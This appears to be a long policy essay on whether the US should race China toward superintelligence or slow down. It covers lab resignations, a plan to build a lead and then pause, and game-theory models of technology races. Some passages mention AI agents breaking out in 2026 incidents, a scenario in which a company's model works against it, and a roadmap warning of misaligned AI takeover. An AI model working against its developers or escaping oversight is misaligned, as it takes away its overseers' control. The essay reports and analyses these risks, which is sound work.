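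The race may not be to blame for every safety failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring, and that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap lasting eleven months. Those could be the ordinary mistakes of a company that is growing quickly. Competition also does not make caution impossible. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the 2026 incidents, and Mowshowitz counts Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model among decisions that cost it a lot. Still, the slowdown in training came after agents had broken out, and the argument concerns whether labs will be cautious before such incidents happen.

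Most of these examples involve American companies competing with each other, and a law that applied to all of them could relieve the competitive pressure without any agreement with China. Fear that China would benefit often prevents such a law, which is how the rivalry between countries makes the rivalry between companies worse. Formal models can help show how much competition it takes before safety suffers.

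### Fear of the other side's breakthrough

A race can also lead to war before anyone wins. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, raised this possibility in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act while it still can. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed an American lab was months away from AI that could disarm their nuclear forces, they might consider sabotaging its data centers safer than waiting.

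The more decisive the advantage that Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect from staying ahead, the more reason a losing state has to attack before the winner gets it. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes this point central to its case against racing. But the danger depends on leaders believing the forecasts. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a source of economic growth is unlikely to start a war over it. Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons would also be far more dangerous than bombing Osirak, so hacking and sabotage seem more likely.

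Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried about the power a winner would hold. OpenAI's history shows how this fear can feed a race. In a 2017 email made public through a lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded Elon Musk that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would create one, and Sutskever feared a structure that would let Musk do the same. Musk later founded a lab of his own. People who distrusted each other with the technology responded by building competing labs that they trusted more.

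Governments and today's labs can reason the same way. Bengio writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company thinks it must get there first because it is the only one that would use the technology morally. They cannot all be right. Supporters of staying ahead worry about the CCP winning, whereas supporters of slowing down worry about giving anyone that much power. Someone who trusts American courts and elections to restrain an American winner will find this less alarming.

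Talk of a race may do harm even when nobody is racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it encourages corner-cutting and makes cooperation harder, because a government that thinks it is in a race will think caution could make it lose. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing toward superintelligence, and that acting on the belief that it was could help make it true.

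### The people who left

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". As Stanciuc explains, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure it was under. He said his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

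Three days later Benton published his own reasons for leaving. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high", and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He was moving to METR, partly because he thought nobody would find the political will to slow down while outsiders could not see what was happening at the frontier.

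In October Bengio urged everyone who truly prioritized safety to leave the frontier labs. He rejected the argument that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China, saying that neither country and none of the companies were prepared to build it safely. He compares the present to 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, he says, neither side would leave the race first.

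These are people with inside knowledge or great expertise, and Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at one of the world's leading labs. But they are few, and many of their colleagues, including Hubinger, looked at the same facts and stayed. Bengio also has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

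### What if only the careful slow down?

The main objection is that current models have caused no catastrophe, despite years of predictions, and that a slowdown would hand the frontier to whoever worries least about the risks. Amodei has long argued that a careful company does more good at the frontier, where it can start a "race to the top" by showing others how to build AI responsibly. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he cites Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, as costly steps it took while competing. Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House agreement with the labs in September.

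The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence against the case for slowing down than it seems, because that case concerns systems much more capable than today's. METR's reviewers attribute the current low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities. But a theory that predicts no catastrophe until it is too late is hard to test, so supporters of a slowdown should say what would change their minds. A reasonable answer would be for a lab to show outsiders that its safeguards would hold even if its model were capable of serious harm, which Anthropic's August report did not do.

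The second part is right about any lab or country that slows down alone. It also counts against Bengio's advice to leave. If the most worried researchers go, less worried people will replace them, and the models may arrive just as soon with less work on their safety. Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information the public does not have. His advice makes sense only if people leaving changes what governments and the public demand, or if those who leave do more good elsewhere, as Benton hopes to.

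The reply to this, as to Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China, is that the rivals should slow down together. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026). Even American companies would have trouble slowing down together now. Benton notes that an agreement to hold back could expose them to antitrust liability, since antitrust law exists to make companies compete.

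## Gaining a lead in order to slow down later

Many people fear both that a hostile state will develop powerful AI first and that humans will lose control of it. They propose building a lead over China now and using it up later. When AI comes close to being dangerous, the leader would stop making its models more capable and work on safety for as long as the lead allows, or use its advantage to get China to accept rules. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause, which would use up part of a two-year lead, was an early version of this plan.

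### Anthropic's version

Anthropic worries that in a close race, companies will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. In May 2026 it estimated that the United States was at least several months ahead of China. It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible by 2028 if Washington closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. Chinese labs would then not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead, because Washington could then offer Beijing stronger incentives to cooperate.

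It is less clear how the extra time would make AI safer. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and democracies use the time to set rules and norms. A long lead would relieve the pressure from China, but American companies would still be competing with one another.

Amodei had proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear, if temporary, advantage in AI by securing its chip supply, denying chips to adversaries and scaling up quickly. Backed by military superiority, the coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. By September 2026 he wanted the democracies to coordinate to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that their companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of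 progress, with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments as a further step. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If he is right, a month's lead is worth much more at some times than at others, and a leader who stops too early wastes it.

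### How many months safety needs

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they require and how much time they would provide. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work. A committed US government might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead, which he puts at two to nine months.

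The draft roadmap summarized in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* is for a company in that last position. It assumes the company has a lead of one to twelve months and managers willing to slow down for several of those months. The company keeps going until its models could take over AI research, including safety research, and then pauses. Waiting until then makes each month of the pause most productive, because the models can do much of the safety work. The company uses the pause to make the models trustworthy enough to put in charge of developing their successors. It has to save part of its lead so that the models also have time to develop those successors carefully.

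Gaining a lead in order to slow down later is a bet that the risks before the stopping point are tolerable. The roadmap says that, with so little time, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and it expects real companies to do something less sensible than the plan.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has an ending in which such a pause works. A fictional American company finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. An oversight committee chooses to slow down, and the company shuts off the model, returns to an older one and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The president gives the company computing power from other American labs so that it stays ahead of China. The company succeeds, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his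 colleagues did not present this ending as a recommendation.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, doubts that a lead could ever be long enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

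Even Anthropic's 24 months would be too short if Lifland is right, though they might be enough if Amodei is. Nobody can reliably estimate how long the work will take, so a lead of a few months is better seen as a chance to catch some serious problems than as enough time to solve alignment.

### A four-month pause on a seven-month lead

Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead, meaning that its closest Chinese rival would need seven months at its usual pace to match the developer's best model. The developer stops improving its models for four months to work on safety, while the rival carries on. When the pause ends, the developer has to build its next, more dangerous model with a lead of only three months. A second four-month pause would put it a month behind.

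The pause would not immediately reduce the usual measure of the US lead, which is the time since an American model reached the rival's current level. That measure would still be seven months on the day the pause ended. It would drop to three only when the rival passed the level at which the developer had stopped.

If the rival makes all its progress by copying, always seven months after the original, the pause shortens the lead only temporarily. The rival gains on the developer during the pause because it still has seven months of earlier work to copy. But once it reaches the level at which the developer stopped, it has nothing new to copy for four months, so eleven months after the pause began, the lead is back to seven months. The roadmap similarly calls an early slowdown "basically free" when China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. A real rival does some work of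 its own, so the lasting loss of lead would fall somewhere between these two cases.

Theft is much worse for the developer. If the rival steals the model's weights two months into the pause, and has the chips and skill to build on them, the lead disappears immediately. By the end of the pause, the rival has had two months to improve the stolen model and is ahead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if other states can steal it. Parrack says the labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and that one benefit of slowing down is time to fix this. A developer that plans to pause would do better to secure its weights first.

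Parrack is nevertheless fairly relaxed about the lead lost during a pause, because he thinks the real American advantage is computing power. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, the developer in the example would gain 0.9 months on its rival each month after the pause, and would win back the four months in about four and a half. The estimate is rough and assumes the advantage in chips lasts. Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees.

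All of this takes the seven-month lead as given. If the developer got it by sprinting, it also brought dangerous models closer. Gaining three months of lead by reaching the danger point six months sooner would leave less time for safety overall. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lead that comes from chip controls or better security does not have this drawback.

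### Would the leader stop?

On September 23, 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He added that being in a competitive race was no reason to make rash decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that this undercut the industry's usual argument that it is in a race it cannot escape.

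OpenAI soon provided an example when it confirmed on September 28 that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already said that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

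So a leading developer will sometimes hold back to its own disadvantage, but the plan requires much more. A company can continue its research while withholding a finished model, and Parrack describes OpenAI's training pauses that summer as forced. A leader following the plan would have to stop for months when its models were most valuable and before anything had gone badly wrong. It might also have to answer to shareholders. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had put off its own for the year while it continued its safety efforts.

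A pause can also slow AI progress much less than its length suggests. Lifland and his colleagues modeled two voluntary steps by Anthropic. The first was a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continued. They estimated that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The second was an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. They estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but the four-month pause in the example clearly has to cover research as well as training.

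Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the plan works only if a company also stops when it has no idea how to make its next model safe, even if it remains confident that safe AI is possible.

### Who decides when

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company has mixed motives because stopping alone would cost it money, while a rule that slowed everyone might protect its position.

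The decision also requires knowing how dangerous the new model is and how close the rival has come. The developer knows the most about its own model, but even it may be wrong, as METR's review of Anthropic suggested. Intelligence agencies may know more than the developer about the rival.

No single company can use the national lead for safety on its own. If a second American lab is only weeks behind, a lab that pauses for four months loses first place to it. The United States is still as far ahead of China, but the leading lab may be less careful. The American labs would therefore have to slow together. The four biggest endorsed a slower pace in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

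Amodei would put independent evaluators inside every frontier company and let the government block training runs and internal use as well as releases. Lifland supports both ideas, but he expects the judgments to be contested because the science of measuring the risk is so immature. Government control would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but it would also give the decision to an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown and might never choose to use the lead for one.

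### How the rival responds

Anthropic's claim that a large advantage helps in negotiations has some merit. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks China might plausibly agree to an international slowdown, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. If China had already caught up, it would have less reason to agree.

But Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, and a tie would end the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and wants Washington to have a threat ready to bring about a mutual deal. On this view, much of the lead's value in bargaining depends on whether the United States is willing to give some of it up. Beijing wants looser chip controls, but Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".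 China might still agree to measures that protect it from accidents, but it seems unlikely to agree to stay behind.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It could spend more on its own chips or try harder to steal American models. In the worst case, it could attack before the advantage became decisive, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Chinese leaders would have trouble telling whether the United States wanted the lead for safety or for domination, because the same chips and data centers serve both purposes. A public commitment to pause at a stated level of capability might reassure them, but they would also learn from it when stealing the model would gain them the most.

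## What models of technology races show

Whether a lead makes AI safer or just provokes the rival depends partly on incentives. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what two rivals would do under stated assumptions, but not to learn how dangerous AI is or what Chinese leaders want. Small changes in those assumptions can change the predicted outcome from careful to reckless.

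### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later ones extend. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

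A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by a gap D, the team behind has to decide whether to cut safety to overtake the leader.

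1. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − D.
2. If it does so, it can expect a payoff of about s − D.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).
4. Cutting safety therefore pays when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The gap D is measured in the same units as safety, so D = 0.2 means the leader is ahead by as much as a team would gain from giving up a fifth of full precautions.

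| Gap (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and so does halving the enmity, so the result supports both staying ahead and building trust with the rival. But if the measures that double the lead also double the enmity, as in the last row, the leader is no safer than before. Chip controls could plausibly have both effects.

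The formula also gives the same result whichever country leads. Under it, a large Chinese lead would be as safe as a large American one, so the case for an American lead also depends on American developers being more careful or a Chinese victory being worse. The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing more by going faster, whereas real companies earn money from faster releases.

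In models of technology races, a larger lead can lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that in this line of research, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high, which supporters of staying ahead usually think it is.

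### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 3 and enmity is complete (e = 1), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

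Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

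More surprisingly, teams can have more reason to cut corners on safety when everyone's capability is public. A team close behind the leader can then see that a small cut in safety could put it in front, whereas a team that doesn't know any team's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of knowing each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. In Armstrong's model, the higher score always wins. If luck also matters, cutting safety improves a side's chances less, so both sides take more care. Knowing each other's capabilities then usually makes the race safer than when each side knows only its own, because a state that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

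They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their opposite case is the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, which publicly proved that the rivals were close and set off a race. They chose their four cases to fit the model, and four are too few to test it.

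Their account of the atomic bomb may be more relevant to AI. Scientists in several countries published their results on nuclear fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible. They became secretive and took more risks once success looked likely. If AGI follows the same pattern, the race will become more dangerous as it becomes clearer how to build it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each side then invests less in safety because its own caution protects it less. Assuming autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, a democracy invests less in safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

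### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Aschenbrenner thought an arms control deal on superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because each side would be too tempted to break out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a high enough risk of disaster turns the race into a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and otherwise the rabbit.

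Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing it −1 and a disaster −9, and that if neither side builds superintelligence both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The first number in each cell below is the average payoff for the United States and the second is China's. With a 5% chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China builds |
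|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **US builds** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

With a 20% chance of disaster, it is a stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| **US builds** | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

In the first table, the United States does better by building, regardless of what China does. In the second, it does better by pausing if China pauses. A joint pause is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. With these payoffs, the game switches from the first table to the second at a 10% chance of disaster. If a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the chance would have to be above 50%. One commenter on the essay suggested that leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from aging and death.

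The worse it would be to lose, the more trust a pause requires, although the payoff for losing does not affect where the game changes, as the essay points out. In the second table, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, it would need to be about 71% sure. So someone who greatly fears a Chinese victory can agree that the race is a stag hunt and still refuse to stop first. This is why Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma, and why verification matters so much to supporters of a slowdown.

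Both governments also have to see the danger. Suppose American leaders put the chance of disaster at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. China would build regardless of what the United States did. Knowing this, the United States would build too, since a payoff of −1.8 is better than −2.6. Each government therefore has good reason to share evidence of danger with the other, because the less worried side decides the outcome.

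The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the dividing line differently. In its model, developing AGI first is worth A, developing it second is worth B, and hasty development has a shared cost c. A country that develops AGI carefully against a hasty rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Otherwise, both joint caution and a joint race are stable. For example, if a careful country had a one-in-four chance of coming first, joint caution would be stable only if the shared cost exceeded a quarter of the first mover's advantage, A − B. A country can therefore make cooperation easier by reducing the advantage of haste, as well as by convincing others of the danger.

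### How a lead changes the game

These tables treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one can be ahead. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to.

In a winner-takes-all race where a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable if the two states are evenly matched and the more capable state usually wins. Each would still race if it expected the other to. If one state instead has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it would pause whatever its rival did, since it would still have a 62% chance of winning if the rival raced. The trailing state would race even if the leader paused, because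 that would be its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion".

A lead thus makes the side ahead more willing to stop and the side behind less willing. This supports the idea that a country can gain a lead and use it for safety, but it counts against the hope that a large lead will bring China into a joint slowdown. In the model, the joint pause returns if the disaster is made worse or if the winner gains less over the loser, for instance through a promise to share the benefits. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper concedes that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

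### When rivals can respond to each other

A country that breaks an agreement may be caught before it wins the race, and its rival can then respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, and can become more likely as the gap grows.

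If the risk is low, the companies always race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (advancing no faster than safety research) are both stable, and neither company can bring about pacing just by slowing down, because the result also depends on its rival. If the risk is high, it no longer makes sense for both to race forever. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not remove the danger of a race.

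When one company is ahead, pacing means that the leader holds back until the follower has caught up, and then both advance together. The leader therefore loses its lead, which is what Anthropic and Amodei want to avoid. The leader also has to stop in time. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the losses and risks of waiting become so large that the leader does better to keep racing. A country that puts off slowing down until it has a larger lead could therefore wait too long.

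Secrecy makes this worse because when companies can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to shorten it. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they studied companies that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if its rival does, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition.

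The two models describe different uses of information, so this result need not contradict Armstrong's warning about it. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety in a race where each side chooses once, but in a continuing relationship the same knowledge lets each side see whether the other is cheating and respond. Openness is therefore more useful as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust needed for agreements.

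The threat of a response also weakens as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues examine a repeated game that ends when somebody develops AGI. Even when the prize for being first outweighs the shared danger, two countries may cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. As AGI approaches, those interim benefits matter less and the prize matters more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, found that adding cumulative existential risks to a series of such games could create conditions for cooperation. Countries may therefore have more reason to cooperate as they become more aware of the danger, but less as AGI gets closer.

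### Weighing disaster against a rival's victory

A government also has to decide which risks it would rather take. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of disaster and slowing down carries a 5% chance. Without a disaster, the rival would prevail 20% of the time if the government races and 50% if it slows down.

Count the loss from a disaster as 1 and the loss from a rival's victory as v. The expected losses are:

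- Racing: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.20)v = 0.20 + 0.16v
- Slowing down: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.50)v = 0.05 + 0.475v

Racing is better only if v is more than 0.15 ÷ 0.315, or about 0.48, which means the rival's victory would have to be more than about 48% as bad as the disaster. The next table shows how this threshold moves when one input changes at a time.

| Input and starting value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
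|---|---|---|
| Disaster if racing (20%) | 17% as bad (at 10%) | 75% as bad (at 30%) |
| Disaster if slowing (5%) | 57% as bad (at 1%) | 34% as bad (at 10%) |
| Rival prevails if racing (20%) | 38% as bad (at 10%) | 64% as bad (at 30%) |
| Rival prevails if slowing (50%) | 68% as bad (at 40%) | 37% as bad (at 60%) |

Of these inputs, the danger added by racing affects the answer most, but the kind of slowdown matters even more. If both countries slowed down together and the rival's chance of prevailing stayed at 20%, racing would be better only if the rival's victory were five times as bad as the disaster. If the United States slowed down alone, lowering the chance of disaster only to 15% and raising the rival's chance to 70%, racing would be better even if the rival's victory were just 11% as bad as the disaster.

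Arithmetic can't settle how bad a rival's victory would be. If the disaster is human extinction, some people would consider even a lasting dictatorship far less than half as bad, because people living under it might one day escape, but others would disagree. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, the chance of war and every outcome between victory and defeat.

### What the models leave out

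In Armstrong's model, a team can always achieve perfect safety by giving up enough speed. The models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues keep this assumption. But if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a leader could use its whole lead on safety and still fail. A lead would then be worth less than the formula suggests, and a long joint slowdown would be worth more.

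*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players and treats the rate at which safety improves as fixed and the same for both. Fudenberg and Koh also take this rate as given. Neither model includes the option of spending more on safety research, which might serve a government better than changing its speed in the race.

Each country in these models is also a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election may want something different from what serves the country in the long run, and the labs have aims of their own. A joint pause that suits both governments might still fail if neither can control its companies.

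The models also leave out distillation and theft. A laggard that can copy the leader has less reason to cut safety in order to catch up, but the leader also has a smaller lead to give up for safety. In most of the models, a single prize goes to whoever finishes first. Abraham and colleagues note that the second country might do better by learning from the first, or by using AI more widely. Such models are a poor fit for the contest without a finish line that Anthropic describes.

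In Armstrong's model, a leader with no close rival would choose complete safety. A leader that wrongly believes it has a close rival would cut safety needlessly. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States put speed before safety in building the atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

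## Whether China is racing for the same goal

The Chinese government mostly wants AI used across the economy, while the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. There is more evidence about these aims than the scientists who built the atomic bomb had about Germany's work, because Beijing publishes its plans and the company heads talk about their goals.

If Beijing has no project to build superintelligence, the United States has less reason to hurry, and Beijing might give up little that it wants by joining a slowdown. But even if China has no interest in AGI, it could still use less advanced AI for surveillance and cyberattacks, so the United States would still have some reason to stay ahead.

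### What Beijing pays for

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. He said they wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services. He described China as racing instead to make models cheaper, get more people using them and put them into robots and vehicles.

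The main policy is the AI Plus initiative, which China's cabinet launched in August 2025. It sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, says the initiative made widespread adoption the organizing principle of Chinese AI policy.

State funding mostly fits this account. A key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is AI for robots and other physical machines. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised about $140 billion for AI over five years, but that covered everything from chips to biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 essay written as a debate between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a skeptic, points out that this is $28 billion a year, while the American Stargate project planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing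 power alone. When China's industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it had in mind data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The essay concludes that the skeptic has the stronger case, especially about the government.

Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it because of a chip shortage. If the shortage is the reason, Beijing's aims could change once it has more chips. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them across small, underused ones. That looks more like weak conviction than a chip shortage, although the figures are now two years old.

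Official language has also shifted. The Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI", and after the Politburo used it in 2023, an article in the party's newspaper explained it as AI that can do many tasks. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and mentions general-purpose models separately. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, concludes that the reading of the term as just "general-purpose AI" is getting harder to defend. Still, she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

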